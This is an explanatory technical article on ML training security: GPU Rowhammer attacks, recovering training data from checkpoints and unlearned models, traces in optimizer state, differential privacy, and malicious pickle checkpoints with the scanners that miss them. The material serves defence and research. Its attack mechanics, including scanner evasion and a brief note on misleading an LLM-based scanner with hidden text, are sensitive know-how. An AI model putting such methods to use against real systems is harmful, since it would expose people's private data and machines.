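Nvidia reported that the GPUThor patterns caused no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e, a later version of HBM, according to The Next Web. This is reassuring for A100 owners, but HBM could still be vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite earlier laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips began to show flips after about 20,000 accesses to a row. Those tests used special equipment that controlled the chips more directly than a program on a real GPU can.

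The A100's protections would only partly help if someone caused bit flips on it. The A100 can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so other users' work would survive. But its ECC is no stronger than the A6000's, and a triple flip could still pass as a corrected error. Newer data-center GPUs use HBM3, which adds error correction inside the memory chips. Researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5, the current type of host memory, but none of the GPU experiments above included HBM3. GPUBreach and similar attacks are therefore a possible but undemonstrated threat to large training runs, whereas fine-tuning on rented or shared A6000s uses hardware on which GPUBreach has been shown to work.

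### Responses from Nvidia and cloud providers

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers in July 2025 to turn on ECC and said the risk depended on the memory chips and the system's settings (The Hacker News, 2025). When Lin and colleagues prepared GPUBreach, two unnamed cloud providers were still offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

The researchers told Nvidia about GPUBreach in November 2025 and later informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid a $600 reward. The reward was small for an attack that gives an ordinary program control of the whole machine, but the attack needed a vulnerable card with ECC off.

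Nvidia issued a new notice on August 21, 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper appeared. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) summarizes the notice for operators of a shared pool of research computers. Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. For systems that need more assurance, it recommends its data-center products. OSG warns that a driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

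### What ECC, the IOMMU and exclusive use protect

ECC is still worth turning on. It blocks the four earlier attacks, and on the A6000 it lengthened GPUThor's preparation from about a minute to four days. The number of corrected errors rises during those days, so an administrator may notice, although the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections. On GDDR6 cards, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, which is probably why some providers leave it off.

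The IOMMU protects the host, so it does not stop a co-tenant from reading token embeddings or weights in GPU memory. Even for the host, its protection depends on the driver. Nvidia states in its notice that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover, which is true for GDDRHammer and GeForge but too optimistic for GPUBreach. Lin and colleagues propose that the driver check every value it receives from the GPU, which would close the route they used and require only a software change.

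Giving each customer a whole GPU protects the data in GPU memory better than either setting, because no other customer's program runs on that GPU. It does not help if the attacker's code is inside the customer's own job, for example in a software package that a training script downloads. Such code may already be able to read that job's data, but GPUBreach could extend its access from one restricted container to the whole machine. The danger is greatest on clusters where many users' containers run on the same computers. GPUBreach would add less access on a virtual machine rented by a single customer, who usually has root access to it already.

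Some providers instead divide a data-center GPU among customers with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each customer a separate hardware partition. Lin and colleagues list the effects of MIG and confidential computing on GPUBreach as unknown. They expect either of two changes to stop the attack on page tables. The driver could keep the tables far from ordinary data, so that a program has no rows next to them, or the hardware could attach a cryptographic check to each entry and reject any that had changed. Preventing the bit flips themselves would require better protection inside the memory chips, which owners cannot add to existing cards.

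## What checkpoints reveal about the training data

GPUBreach requires the attacker to run code on the victim's GPU. An attacker who can only read storage has just the checkpoint files, which normally lack the hidden states and gradients that the earlier attacks need. But the training data shaped the weights in these files and left traces in Adam's moments. How much of the data an attacker can recover depends largely on how many checkpoints they have. The experiments below used models that researchers had trained, fine-tuned or published for research.

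### Rebuilding images from one set of weights

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), by Haim, Vardi and colleagues, introduced a way to rebuild training images from the weights of a small classifier. The method depends on what happens when training continues long after the classifier gets every training example right. The weights keep growing, but the proportions between them settle down. Under certain conditions, they approach a solution of this problem, or at least a point that meets the standard requirements for one:

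minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

Here θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and f is the network's output. The classifier looks for the smallest weights that still put every image on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. The requirements are called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, and one of them, stationarity, is useful to an attacker:

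θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The finished weights θ are a sum of gradients, one for each training image, each scaled by a multiplier λ. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and multipliers that produce it. Images that the network classifies with more than the minimum margin have λ = 0, so they contribute nothing to the sum.

In a linear classifier, the gradient is the image itself. For example, a training set might have three images of two pixels each: (2, 0) and (3, 0) with label +1, and (0, 1) with label −1. The solution is θ = (0.5, −1), which equals 0.25 × (2, 0) − 1 × (0, 1). The image (3, 0) has a margin of 1.5 and doesn't contribute to θ. An attacker who sees only (0.5, −1) can't identify the other two images, because (1, 0) and (0, 2) with multipliers of 0.5 give the same sum.

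A deeper network gives many more equations, one for each weight. For example, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units that takes 784-pixel images as input has about 1.8 million weights, while 500 such images contain only 392,000 pixel values.

### Why the optimizer matters

The equation above holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies each batch's gradient directly. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) derives the corresponding conditions for Muon and Adam. Each optimizer favors weights that are small by a different measure. For SGD, the measure is the ordinary length of the weight vector. For Muon, it is the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector, and for Adam, it is the size of the largest single weight.

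These measures determine how much the attacker's sum has to match. With SGD, the sum must reproduce the proportions of all 1.8 million weights. With Muon, it must match the directions that each matrix stretches most, which takes about 2,000 numbers for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. With Adam, it must match only the positions and signs of the largest weights, and far too many sets of images satisfy that condition. For example, if the weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0.2), the sum can be (3, −1, 0), (1, −7, 0) or any other vector with a positive first entry, a negative second entry and a zero third entry.

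The experiments used 500 images at a time from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs. The table gives the structural similarity between the 30 best reconstructions and the real images. A score of 1 means the two images are identical, and Habani and colleagues treat anything above 0.4 as recognizable.

| Optimizer | MNIST, odd or even | CIFAR-10, vehicle or animal | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
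|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SGD | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Adam | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Muon scored higher than SGD even though its condition contains less information. The likely reason is that Muon reached a very low loss within 10,000 updates, whereas SGD needed a million, and the attack works only once the weights are close to their final proportions. In another test, with 100 photographs and longer training, SGD scored 0.62, Muon 0.70 and Adam 0.15. The "Muon" networks also used SGD for their first and last layers, so their scores don't reflect Muon alone.

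Adam's low scores are not a guarantee, because the theory assumes that the small constant ε in Adam's formula is negligible, and Habani and colleagues tested only this type of attack.

It is also unclear how much of a reconstruction comes from the weights. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) found that success depended heavily on what the attacker already knew about the data. The best reconstructions got much worse as the attacker's starting guesses moved away from the data's true scale. Habani and colleagues, however, obtained recognizable pictures from Muon without adding any preference for natural-looking images. The two findings may be compatible, since any search needs starting guesses, and guesses on the right scale are themselves prior knowledge.

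Language models fall far short of these conditions. The theory requires that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, which is not true of attention layers. It also requires a training loss close to zero, which a model trained only once on most of its text never reaches. Tokens are another obstacle because they are integers, so an attacker can't adjust them gradually like pixels. Attacks on gradients avoid this problem by adjusting vectors and looking up the tokens afterwards, but an attacker working from a checkpoint would have to do this for the whole training set at once.

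### Text that a model has memorized

An attacker with a single language model can instead look for text that the model has memorized, meaning text it can reproduce word for word. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model may be too small to memorize its whole pretraining corpus but can easily memorize a fine-tuning dataset, which may take up less than 1 GB, far less than the model itself.

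Extracting the training text is harder. Prompting Dai and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 revealed none of the email addresses in its training data, though the addresses may still have left traces in the probabilities the model assigned to less likely answers.

Experiments on unlearning provide evidence of such traces. Unlearning adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their data. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about postcodes with nonsense and so scored 100% for forgetting. But when the testers restricted which tokens an unlearned model could output, it often gave the correct private information, and in one case the forgetting score fell to 3%. A model's ordinary answers are therefore a poor test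 of what its weights contain.

*TRACE* (2026) measured how much exact text a search can recover from memorization. The search looked for sentences with low perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on samples from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, this search rebuilt up to 37.5% of the targeted samples exactly. The search used a list of the tokens in those samples, obtained from a second checkpoint. With a less selective list, it rebuilt about 14%.

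### Comparing a model before and after an update

A second checkpoint is useful because most of what the model has learned is the same in both checkpoints. Any differences probably come from data that the company added or removed in between.

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) studied this with small models of the time. It scored each phrase by adding up the increases in its tokens' probabilities from the old model to the new one. If the old model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 and the new model assigns them 0.6 and 0.7, the phrase scores 0.59 + 0.68 = 1.27. A common phrase to which both models assign high probabilities scores close to zero. The attacker builds phrases one token at a time and keeps the ones with the highest scores.

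In one test, researchers trained a model on Reddit comments and then retrained it with added messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the messages. A search that started from the word "Turkey" and compared the two models ranked this phrase second. A search of the newer model alone did not find it among the first 10,000 results.

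They also planted invented phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", to control how often each one occurred. The comparison could recover a phrase even when the update changed only 0.0001% of the training data. Phrases made of rare words were the easiest to find, as was also true when recovering text from hidden states.

Training an existing model further on new data leaked more than retraining it from scratch on all the data. However, another round of training on other text cut one planted phrase's score from 3.27 to 0.26 out of 5. Someone who misses the checkpoint saved just after training on the private text may therefore learn much less.

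These results mean that if a company honors a deletion request by retraining its model without the person's data, an attacker with both the old and new models can work out what was deleted. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) demonstrated this on large language models, even with exact unlearning, which includes retraining from scratch without the deleted data. The attack needed the opening words of each text.

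### Recovering deleted text without a prompt

*TRACE* works without any opening words. Its attacker has the weights from before and after approximate unlearning, which changes the existing model instead of retraining it. The attacker first compares the two embedding tables. Rows that changed belong to tokens involved in the unlearning, for the same reason that nonzero gradient rows identify the tokens in a batch.

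The attacker then assembles these tokens into sentences, keeping those that the old model finds fluent and the new one finds surprising. With P as the old model's perplexity and P′ as the new one's, the score is

score = (P′ − P) / Pᴬ

The exponent A grows with the length of the text, so that fluency counts for more as a sentence nears completion. Here are three candidates with made-up perplexities and A = 2:

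| Candidate | P (before) | P′ (after) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patient has asthma | 4 | 40 | 2.25 |
| the patient has the | 50 | 55 | 0.002 |
| has the asthma patient | 300 | 900 | 0.007 |

The last candidate shows the biggest rise in perplexity, but it was never fluent, so the attacker drops it.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on the text, made them unlearn some of it, and counted the unlearned samples that the attack rebuilt exactly. These results are for Llama 2 7B and the simplest unlearning method. TOFU is another unlearning benchmark that consists of questions and answers.

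| Samples unlearned together | TOFU | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 94% |
| 32 | 89% | 88% |
| 128 | 71% | 74% |

Recovery depended strongly on how many times the text was repeated in the original training. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, exact recovery rose from 51% after four passes over the text to 84% after six. Text used only once in pretraining would probably be much harder to recover.

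Common changes to the files gave little protection. Rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits left exact recovery at 95% in one test. Removing half its weights lowered the overlap between the recovered and original text from 0.96 to 0.64, but it also undid much of the unlearning. Adding noise during unlearning made it harder to tell which tokens had changed, but it also weakened the unlearning. Retraining from scratch without the deleted text worked much better, though the attack still rebuilt a small fraction of the samples exactly.

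The attacker can recover training samples without the checkpoint files. After five training passes, the attack recovered 55% of the samples exactly from only the token probabilities of both TinyLlama models, compared with 76% from the weights.

### Finding a public substitute for private data

An attacker may want the benefit of a private dataset rather than its contents. A competitor, for example, might want to train an equally good model. Morris and colleagues designed a method for this called SELECT. It uses a published base model, with weights θ₀, and a version fine-tuned on private data, with weights θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the direction in which the private data moved the model, and SELECT looks for public documents that would move it the same way:

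choose documents x to maximize Σ −∇L(x; θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The score has a minus sign because training moves weights against the gradient of the loss L. If fine-tuning moved two weights by (0.3, −0.1), a document that would move them by (0.2, 0) scores 0.06, and one that would move them by (0, 0.2) scores −0.02.

The procedure has several steps:

1. The fine-tuned model labels each public document, for instance as sports or business news.
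2. The program computes a gradient for each document, using only the model's last layer to save time, and compresses it to 4,096 numbers.
3. It repeats this at several points on a straight line between θ₀ and θ₁, which stand in for the intermediate checkpoints that the attacker lacks.
4. It adds documents one at a time, choosing each according to what the documents already selected contribute.

The last step matters because documents with high individual scores tend to resemble one another. On AG News, a task that sorts news articles into four categories, selecting documents by individual score alone gave 48% accuracy, which is worse than selecting documents at random.

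In the main tests, SELECT picked 1,000 passages out of 10,000 from Wikipedia, and Morris and colleagues trained a new GPT-2 Medium model on them:

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT returns only text that was already public, and in these tests none of it came from the private dataset. The selected passages were only slightly closer in meaning to the private articles than random passages were, with a distance of 1.07 instead of 1.11. The company's loss is commercial, because a competitor could get much of the benefit of a dataset that the company paid for.

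The method poses a privacy risk if the public collection also contains the private documents. Morris and colleagues mixed some of the real fine-tuning data into the public collection, and the selected set came closer to the private one as the share of real data grew. An attacker with a large collection of leaked documents might use the method to narrow down which of them a company had trained on.

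### What a series of checkpoints adds

An attacker with many checkpoints from one run can also learn when particular data was used, most easily from the embedding table. If the model has a separate output matrix, a token's row changes only after the token has occurred in a batch, apart from weight decay, which shrinks all rows slightly. A row that is the same in the checkpoints from steps 100 and 200 but different in the one from step 300 belongs to a token that first occurred between steps 200 and 300.

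*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used this method to check the history of Pythia, a family of research models with published checkpoints and training data. According to Pythia's documentation, some versions of the 160-million-weight model were trained on the same text in the same order. If so, the same rare tokens should have had unchanged rows in each of these versions at each early checkpoint. In several versions the tokens differed, so the documentation was wrong. The unseen tokens identified by the method matched the actual training data with one exception, where the changes were too small for the number format to record.

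In a large pretraining run, this leak soon reveals little. Pythia's batches contain about 2.1 million tokens, and most of its vocabulary occurs in the first one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that only 214 of Pythia's 50,277 vocabulary entries had never occurred by the end of training. Fine-tuning on a small private dataset leaves more rows untouched. Sun and colleagues trained on about 820,000 tokens between checkpoints, so the rows might show when a rare medical term first occurred. However, many such terms consist of several common tokens, whose rows change almost immediately.

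Unseen tokens would still be identifiable under weight decay, which shrinks every row by the same factor, so an untouched row gets shorter but keeps its direction. Tang and colleagues saw this in Pythia's padding rows, which fill out the embedding table and correspond to no text. The direction of these rows stayed the same to more than eight decimal places from the first training step to the last.

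In a model with one table for input and output, every row changes at every step, and the evidence about the training data is weaker. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The rows that had become more alike often belonged to HTML tags and characters from non-Latin scripts. These tokens may have been rare in the tuning data, but the researchers could not confirm this without that data.

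The other weights also record the direction of training between checkpoints. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scored Pythia training texts by how far each would have moved the model toward its final weights. Literary texts scored comparatively high early in the run, and scientific and technical texts did so later. An attacker might use similar scores to test guesses about what a company trained on at a given time. Nishida and colleagues did not try this, and they already had the training text.

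### Traces in Adam's moments

Adam's moments contain recent gradients directly. The figures here follow from Adam's formulas and are not the results of a measured attack. Suppose a batch produced the gradient g for some weight, and k further updates have followed. With the customary constants, that batch still contributes

0.1 × 0.9ᵏ × g to the first moment m, and

0.001 × 0.999ᵏ × g² to the second moment v.

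| Updates since the batch | Share left in m | Share left in v |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | Practically 0 | 0.007 |

The optimizer's first moment reveals more about the training data than the second because it retains the signs of the gradient, which an attacker needs to reconstruct text. However, it covers only the last few dozen updates and mixes their batches together. The second moment retains traces of thousands of updates, but it contains only squared gradients and mixes far more batches.

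The mixing matters less for rare tokens. In a model with a separate output matrix, a token that has never occurred has zeros in its rows of both moments, so a single full checkpoint shows which tokens the run has not yet seen. If a token occurred in exactly one batch, an attacker can even work out when, because g cancels out of this ratio:

m² / v = 10 × (0.81 / 0.999)ᵏ

Suppose the gradient for one entry of the row was 0.02, and 20 updates have followed. The checkpoint holds m = 0.000243 and v = 0.000000392. The ratio m²/v is 0.151, which corresponds to k = 20 updates. The attacker can divide m by 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ to recover the gradient of 0.02. Every entry in the row should give the same k, and if they disagree, the token occurred in more than one batch. This method should work for several hundred updates in 32-bit format, after which m becomes too small to store.

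An attacker with the moments from two consecutive updates can recover the whole gradient of the batch between them:

g = (m_new − 0.9 × m_old) / 0.1

If a weight's first moment went from 0.030 to 0.047, for example, its gradient was 0.2. The attacker could then apply DAGER or a similar attack, with the same limits on batch size. Runs rarely save a checkpoint at every step, but someone who can read live memory could copy the moments before and after an update. The first update needs only one copy, because m starts at zero and afterwards equals 0.1 × g.

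Tang and colleagues found evidence that a single old gradient can remain visible in this way. In three of the Pythia versions, the training program had apparently computed one gradient with a set of starting weights, then replaced those weights without resetting Adam's moments. For one small group of weights, the researchers could calculate that gradient with a formula, and the update they predicted from it pointed in almost the same direction as the real one (cosine similarity 0.997). Although they were checking the models' history rather than looking for private text, the result supports removing optimizer state from a checkpoint before sharing it.

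### Limiting what any one example can leave behind

Differential privacy limits all these leaks at their source by restricting how much any one training example can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let F be the training procedure. F is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr(F(D) ∈ O) ≤ eᵋ × Pr(F(D′) ∈ O) + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 5, the limit is about 148 times.

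In differentially private training, the program computes a separate gradient for each example and scales down any that exceed a fixed length. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to that length, and updates the weights with the result. Ordinary clipping of the whole batch's gradient does not limit how much each example contributes to the update.

Each update uses up some of the privacy allowance, and the program keeps an account of the total. Standard accounting assumes that an attacker sees the noised gradient from every update. The weights depend on the training data only through these gradients, so the guarantee covers every intermediate checkpoint as well as the final model. Comparing two checkpoints, or a thousand, does not get around it. Not everything in memory or in a checkpoint has this protection, however:

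| Data | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Weights in every checkpoint | Yes |
| Adam's moments | Yes, if the program computes them from noised gradients |
| Gradients before noise, activations and token IDs in memory | No |
| Training text in the data loader's saved token buffer | No |

A checkpoint can also include the state of the random-number generator. This state contains no training data, but if the program draws its privacy noise from that generator, someone with the checkpoint could reproduce the noise and subtract it from later gradients. The program should therefore draw the noise from a secure source whose state it does not save.

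The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If it protects single text sequences and a patient's records fill 50 of them, the limit for that patient is 50ε. An ε of 1 per sequence then gives the patient almost no formal protection.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested differential privacy against their comparison attack in 2020. They used a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, and a dataset of about 900,000 tokens:

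| Training | Accuracy at predicting the next token | Score of a planted phrase (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 23% | 3.94 |
| ε = 111 | 13.3% | 0.0021 |
| ε = 5 | 11.9% | 0.00045 |

The attack failed at both settings, even though an ε of 111 gives almost no formal privacy guarantee. But the private models were so poor that they mostly predicted the most common words, so their failure to learn the planted phrase is unsurprising. These figures are too old, and the network too small, to indicate how much differential privacy would reduce a large language model's performance today.

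Protecting training data unavoidably limits some of what a model can learn from it. If a company fine-tunes a model on one hospital's notes and hides everything those notes contributed, the new model cannot be much better than the old one. Protecting each patient separately is more realistic, because the model can still learn what many patients' notes have in common.

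## Checkpoint files that run code when loaded

Extracting training data from a checkpoint requires only read access. Someone who can also replace the file may be able to take over the machine that loads it, because PyTorch checkpoints normally use pickle, which can run code during loading.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. Python follows them in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile in which new items go on top. Restoring a small array of weights takes roughly these steps:

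| Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Import the function that rebuilds arrays | The function |
| Add its arguments: the location of the numbers and the shape 2 × 2 | The function and its arguments |
| Call the function with these arguments | The 2 × 2 array |
| Stop and return the top item | Empty |

Pickle can save almost any Python object because each class can specify the function that rebuilds its objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file can therefore import and call nearly any Python function. An attacker can write a file that imports a function for running operating-system commands and calls it with a command. When the file is loaded, Python runs that command, because it follows the file's instructions just as it would those in a harmless file.

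PyTorch stores a checkpoint as a zip archive, with the loading instructions in one small file and the numbers in separate files. Altering a few hundred bytes of a 112 GB checkpoint can be enough for an attack. The rest of the checkpoint can still load correctly, so training may resume normally.

### Why write access to storage is enough

Code in a checkpoint runs inside the program that loads the checkpoint, with that program's permissions. In a training run, it can read the dataset, the program's access keys, and everything the program keeps in host and GPU memory. AI Psychiatry has to rebuild a model from a memory image, but code inside the training program can get the weights and token IDs directly from PyTorch. It can also alter the next checkpoint.

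Many training programs load the latest checkpoint automatically after a crash, so the attacker often doesn't have to persuade anyone to open the file. Because large runs crash often, the attacker may not have to wait long. When many machines load parts of the same checkpoint, the altered files can let the attacker run code on all of them.

In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cites the case of a ByteDance intern who attacked training runs on a large cluster, partly by inserting malicious code into model checkpoints.

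Amazon warns about the same risk in SageMaker, its cloud service for training models. SageMaker's managed tiered checkpointing uses pickle to load checkpoints from an Amazon S3 storage bucket. According to AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing*, the bucket becomes part of the cluster's trust boundary. Someone who gains write access to the bucket could run code on the cluster without having an account there.

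AWS recommends giving access to checkpoint storage only to users and roles associated with the training cluster, logging that access, and choosing bucket names carefully to avoid hijacking. Many jobs, such as the evaluation tasks at ByteDance, only need to read checkpoints. Read-only access prevents an intruder in one of those jobs from altering the files, but it does not protect the evaluation machines from loading a malicious checkpoint.

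### Nvidia Merlin: resuming a training run

Transformers4Rec, part of Nvidia's Merlin software, is a library for building recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. One of its functions restores the state of a training run from a checkpoint. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, describes how researchers at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative found that this function called PyTorch's loader, torch.load, without any restrictions. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw.)

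Girnus reports a laboratory demonstration in which researchers made a checkpoint containing a command. The command ran before the program had loaded any weights, so checking the model after loading would have been too late. An attacker would need to get such a file loaded, for instance by sharing it as a pretrained model or replacing a checkpoint in storage. If the training program ran as root, the attacker's code would too.

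The flaw affected every version without Nvidia's patch, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The researchers reported it in May 2025, and the public advisory followed in August. The patch allows the loader to rebuild only approved classes.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-33213* (2025) lists another loading flaw in the library's training component. In December 2025, a researcher reported a flaw in the same checkpoint function, and Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI-26-564* (2026) announced an update for it in August 2026. This suggests that the first patch was incomplete.

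### DeepSpeed and PyTorch Lightning: converting a checkpoint

The DeepSpeed library divides the training state among GPUs, so its checkpoint is a folder of many files. PyTorch Lightning includes a function that combines them into one file of 32-bit weights. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe Deserialization in DeepSpeed utility function when loading the model file* (2025) traces how this function finds its input. The function reads the name of a subfolder from a small file. An optimizer file in that subfolder records how DeepSpeed divided the state, and this record determines which model file the function loads.

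The function opened both the optimizer file and the model file without restrictions, so either could run code. An attacker had to alter the folder or send a malicious one, and the victim had to start the conversion. The security company HiddenLayer rated the flaw 7.8 on the usual 0-to-10 severity scale. An engineer may run the conversion months after training, on a workstation, which would expose a computer that wasn't used for training.

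This was one of several loading flaws that HiddenLayer's Kasimir Schulz found in PyTorch Lightning. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple deserialization vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions* (2025) sorts them into five groups. The flaws also affected files loaded from remote servers and checkpoints split across machines. With split checkpoints, loading even a small metadata file could run code, according to HiddenLayer's *Security Advisory* list.

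The CERT Coordination Center first notified Lightning AI, the company behind the library, in April 2024. When the center published its note a year later, it had received no statement from the company and listed no fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) reports that versions up to 2.6.0 still loaded checkpoints without requesting PyTorch's restricted mode.

### Malicious .pth files on Hugging Face

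Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models, and anyone can open an account there. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes several malicious .pth files that one user had uploaded. Two of them were 495 bytes, too small to hold even 250 16-bit weights, so they were not usable language models.

When a program loaded one of these files, the pickle instructions fetched a script from the internet and ran it. The script identified the type of processor and downloaded a matching program of about 2.9 MB. Another .pth file contained the script itself, which downloaded the program from the same Hugging Face account. The program connected to a server running VShell, a remote-control tool that can execute commands and transfer files. The attacker hid the server behind Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that conceals a server's address.

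Anyone who loaded the files on a Linux computer without PyTorch's restricted mode was a potential victim, though Rapid7 names no victims. Hugging Face already showed warnings beside the files. There was no software flaw to patch, because pickle had worked as designed.

### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch's main defense is a setting called weights_only, which replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a stricter one that can't import functions named in the file. It can call only functions on a short approved list, mostly those needed to rebuild arrays. It should therefore have rejected the commands in the Rapid7 files.

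The setting appeared in PyTorch 1.13 in 2022, but users had to turn it on. In November 2024, the developers made it the default, starting with version 2.6. Files containing only plain arrays still load normally, but saved Python objects, including NumPy arrays, may need the user's explicit approval. A full training checkpoint is more likely to need approval than a weights-only file because it may also contain settings and the state of a random-number generator.

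Turning the restriction off is easier than approving each class. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load with the default list of approved classes. Some libraries turn off the restriction in their own code, so their users may not know. The language library flair does this for a model with more than a million downloads.

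*PickleBall* analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need, and blocks the rest. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. Users would still be tempted to turn off the protection to load the remaining fifth of harmless models.

The stricter interpreter has had flaws of its own:

| Flaw | Affected PyTorch versions | Effect despite weights_only | Severity |
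|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | 2.5.1 and earlier | A file could run code | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | Before 2.10.0 | A file could corrupt memory and possibly run code | 8.8 |

Ji'an Zhou found both flaws. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation had described `weights_only` as safe. The attack apparently used files in TorchScript, another PyTorch format, which `torch.load` passed to a separate loader without the same restrictions. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists version 2.6.0 as fixed, so this flaw mainly affected careful users who had turned on `weights_only` in older versions.

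The 2026 flaw also affected versions in which weights_only was the default. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the interpreter applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other types of objects and didn't check whether an array's declared size matched the data in the file. Such errors occur in the interpreter, so a list of approved functions can't prevent them. PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

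The setting also applies only to torch.load. It does not protect a program that calls Python's pickle module directly, as one of the vulnerable PyTorch Lightning components did.

### What scanners miss

Scanners check a pickle file before anyone loads it, flagging functions that are on a list of dangerous ones or missing from a list of safe ones. Many functions have both harmless and harmful uses, so both approaches cause mistakes. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 21 files that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" and found no malicious behavior in any. Most contained image models and called a common Python function to rebuild them.

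Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners on artificial files, 70 groups of malicious ones and 65 of harmless ones:

| Scanner | Malicious groups flagged | Harmless groups flagged | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |

ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave none for 48 of the malicious groups. A company that treated a missing verdict as a pass would have accepted all 48. ModelAudit missed no malicious groups, but it raised so many false alarms that engineers might ignore it. Many of these alarms were for files that could run code but did nothing harmful, and a cautious company might want to reject those anyway.

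Attackers can also design files to avoid detection. Qin and colleagues tried seven files packaged in ways that a training framework could open but a scanner could not. ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, could not scan any of them. Two other files changed a lookup table that pickle uses to find functions by number, so that a number led to a dangerous function. ModelScan scanned both files without flagging them.

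The scanner DITTO lets the framework unpack the file, then follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones. A language model judges what the remaining suspicious steps would do. On its developers' benchmark, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. An attacker might try to mislead the language model with text hidden in the file, so a clean scan is useful evidence but doesn't make an unknown pickle file safe to load on a machine with private data.

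### What safetensors can store

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that people could share weights without executable instructions. A file consists of a header of up to 100 MB followed by raw numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The header lists each array's name, shape, number format and position. The loader copies or maps the numbers and executes no instructions from the file.

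PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, calls safetensors the safest option but the most restricted in what it supports. Weights and Adam's moments fit easily because they are arrays, and random-number generator state and a buffer of token IDs can also be stored as arrays. The step count, learning-rate schedule and dataset paths fit better in a separate text format such as JSON. Programmers have to write code to split and reassemble the training state, whereas pickle saves everything with one command.

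Safetensors also leaves out the code that builds the network. *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats* (Thoemmes, 2024) warns that a model's custom layers can contain malicious code. A user who downloads a safetensors file with an unknown Python script still has to trust the script.

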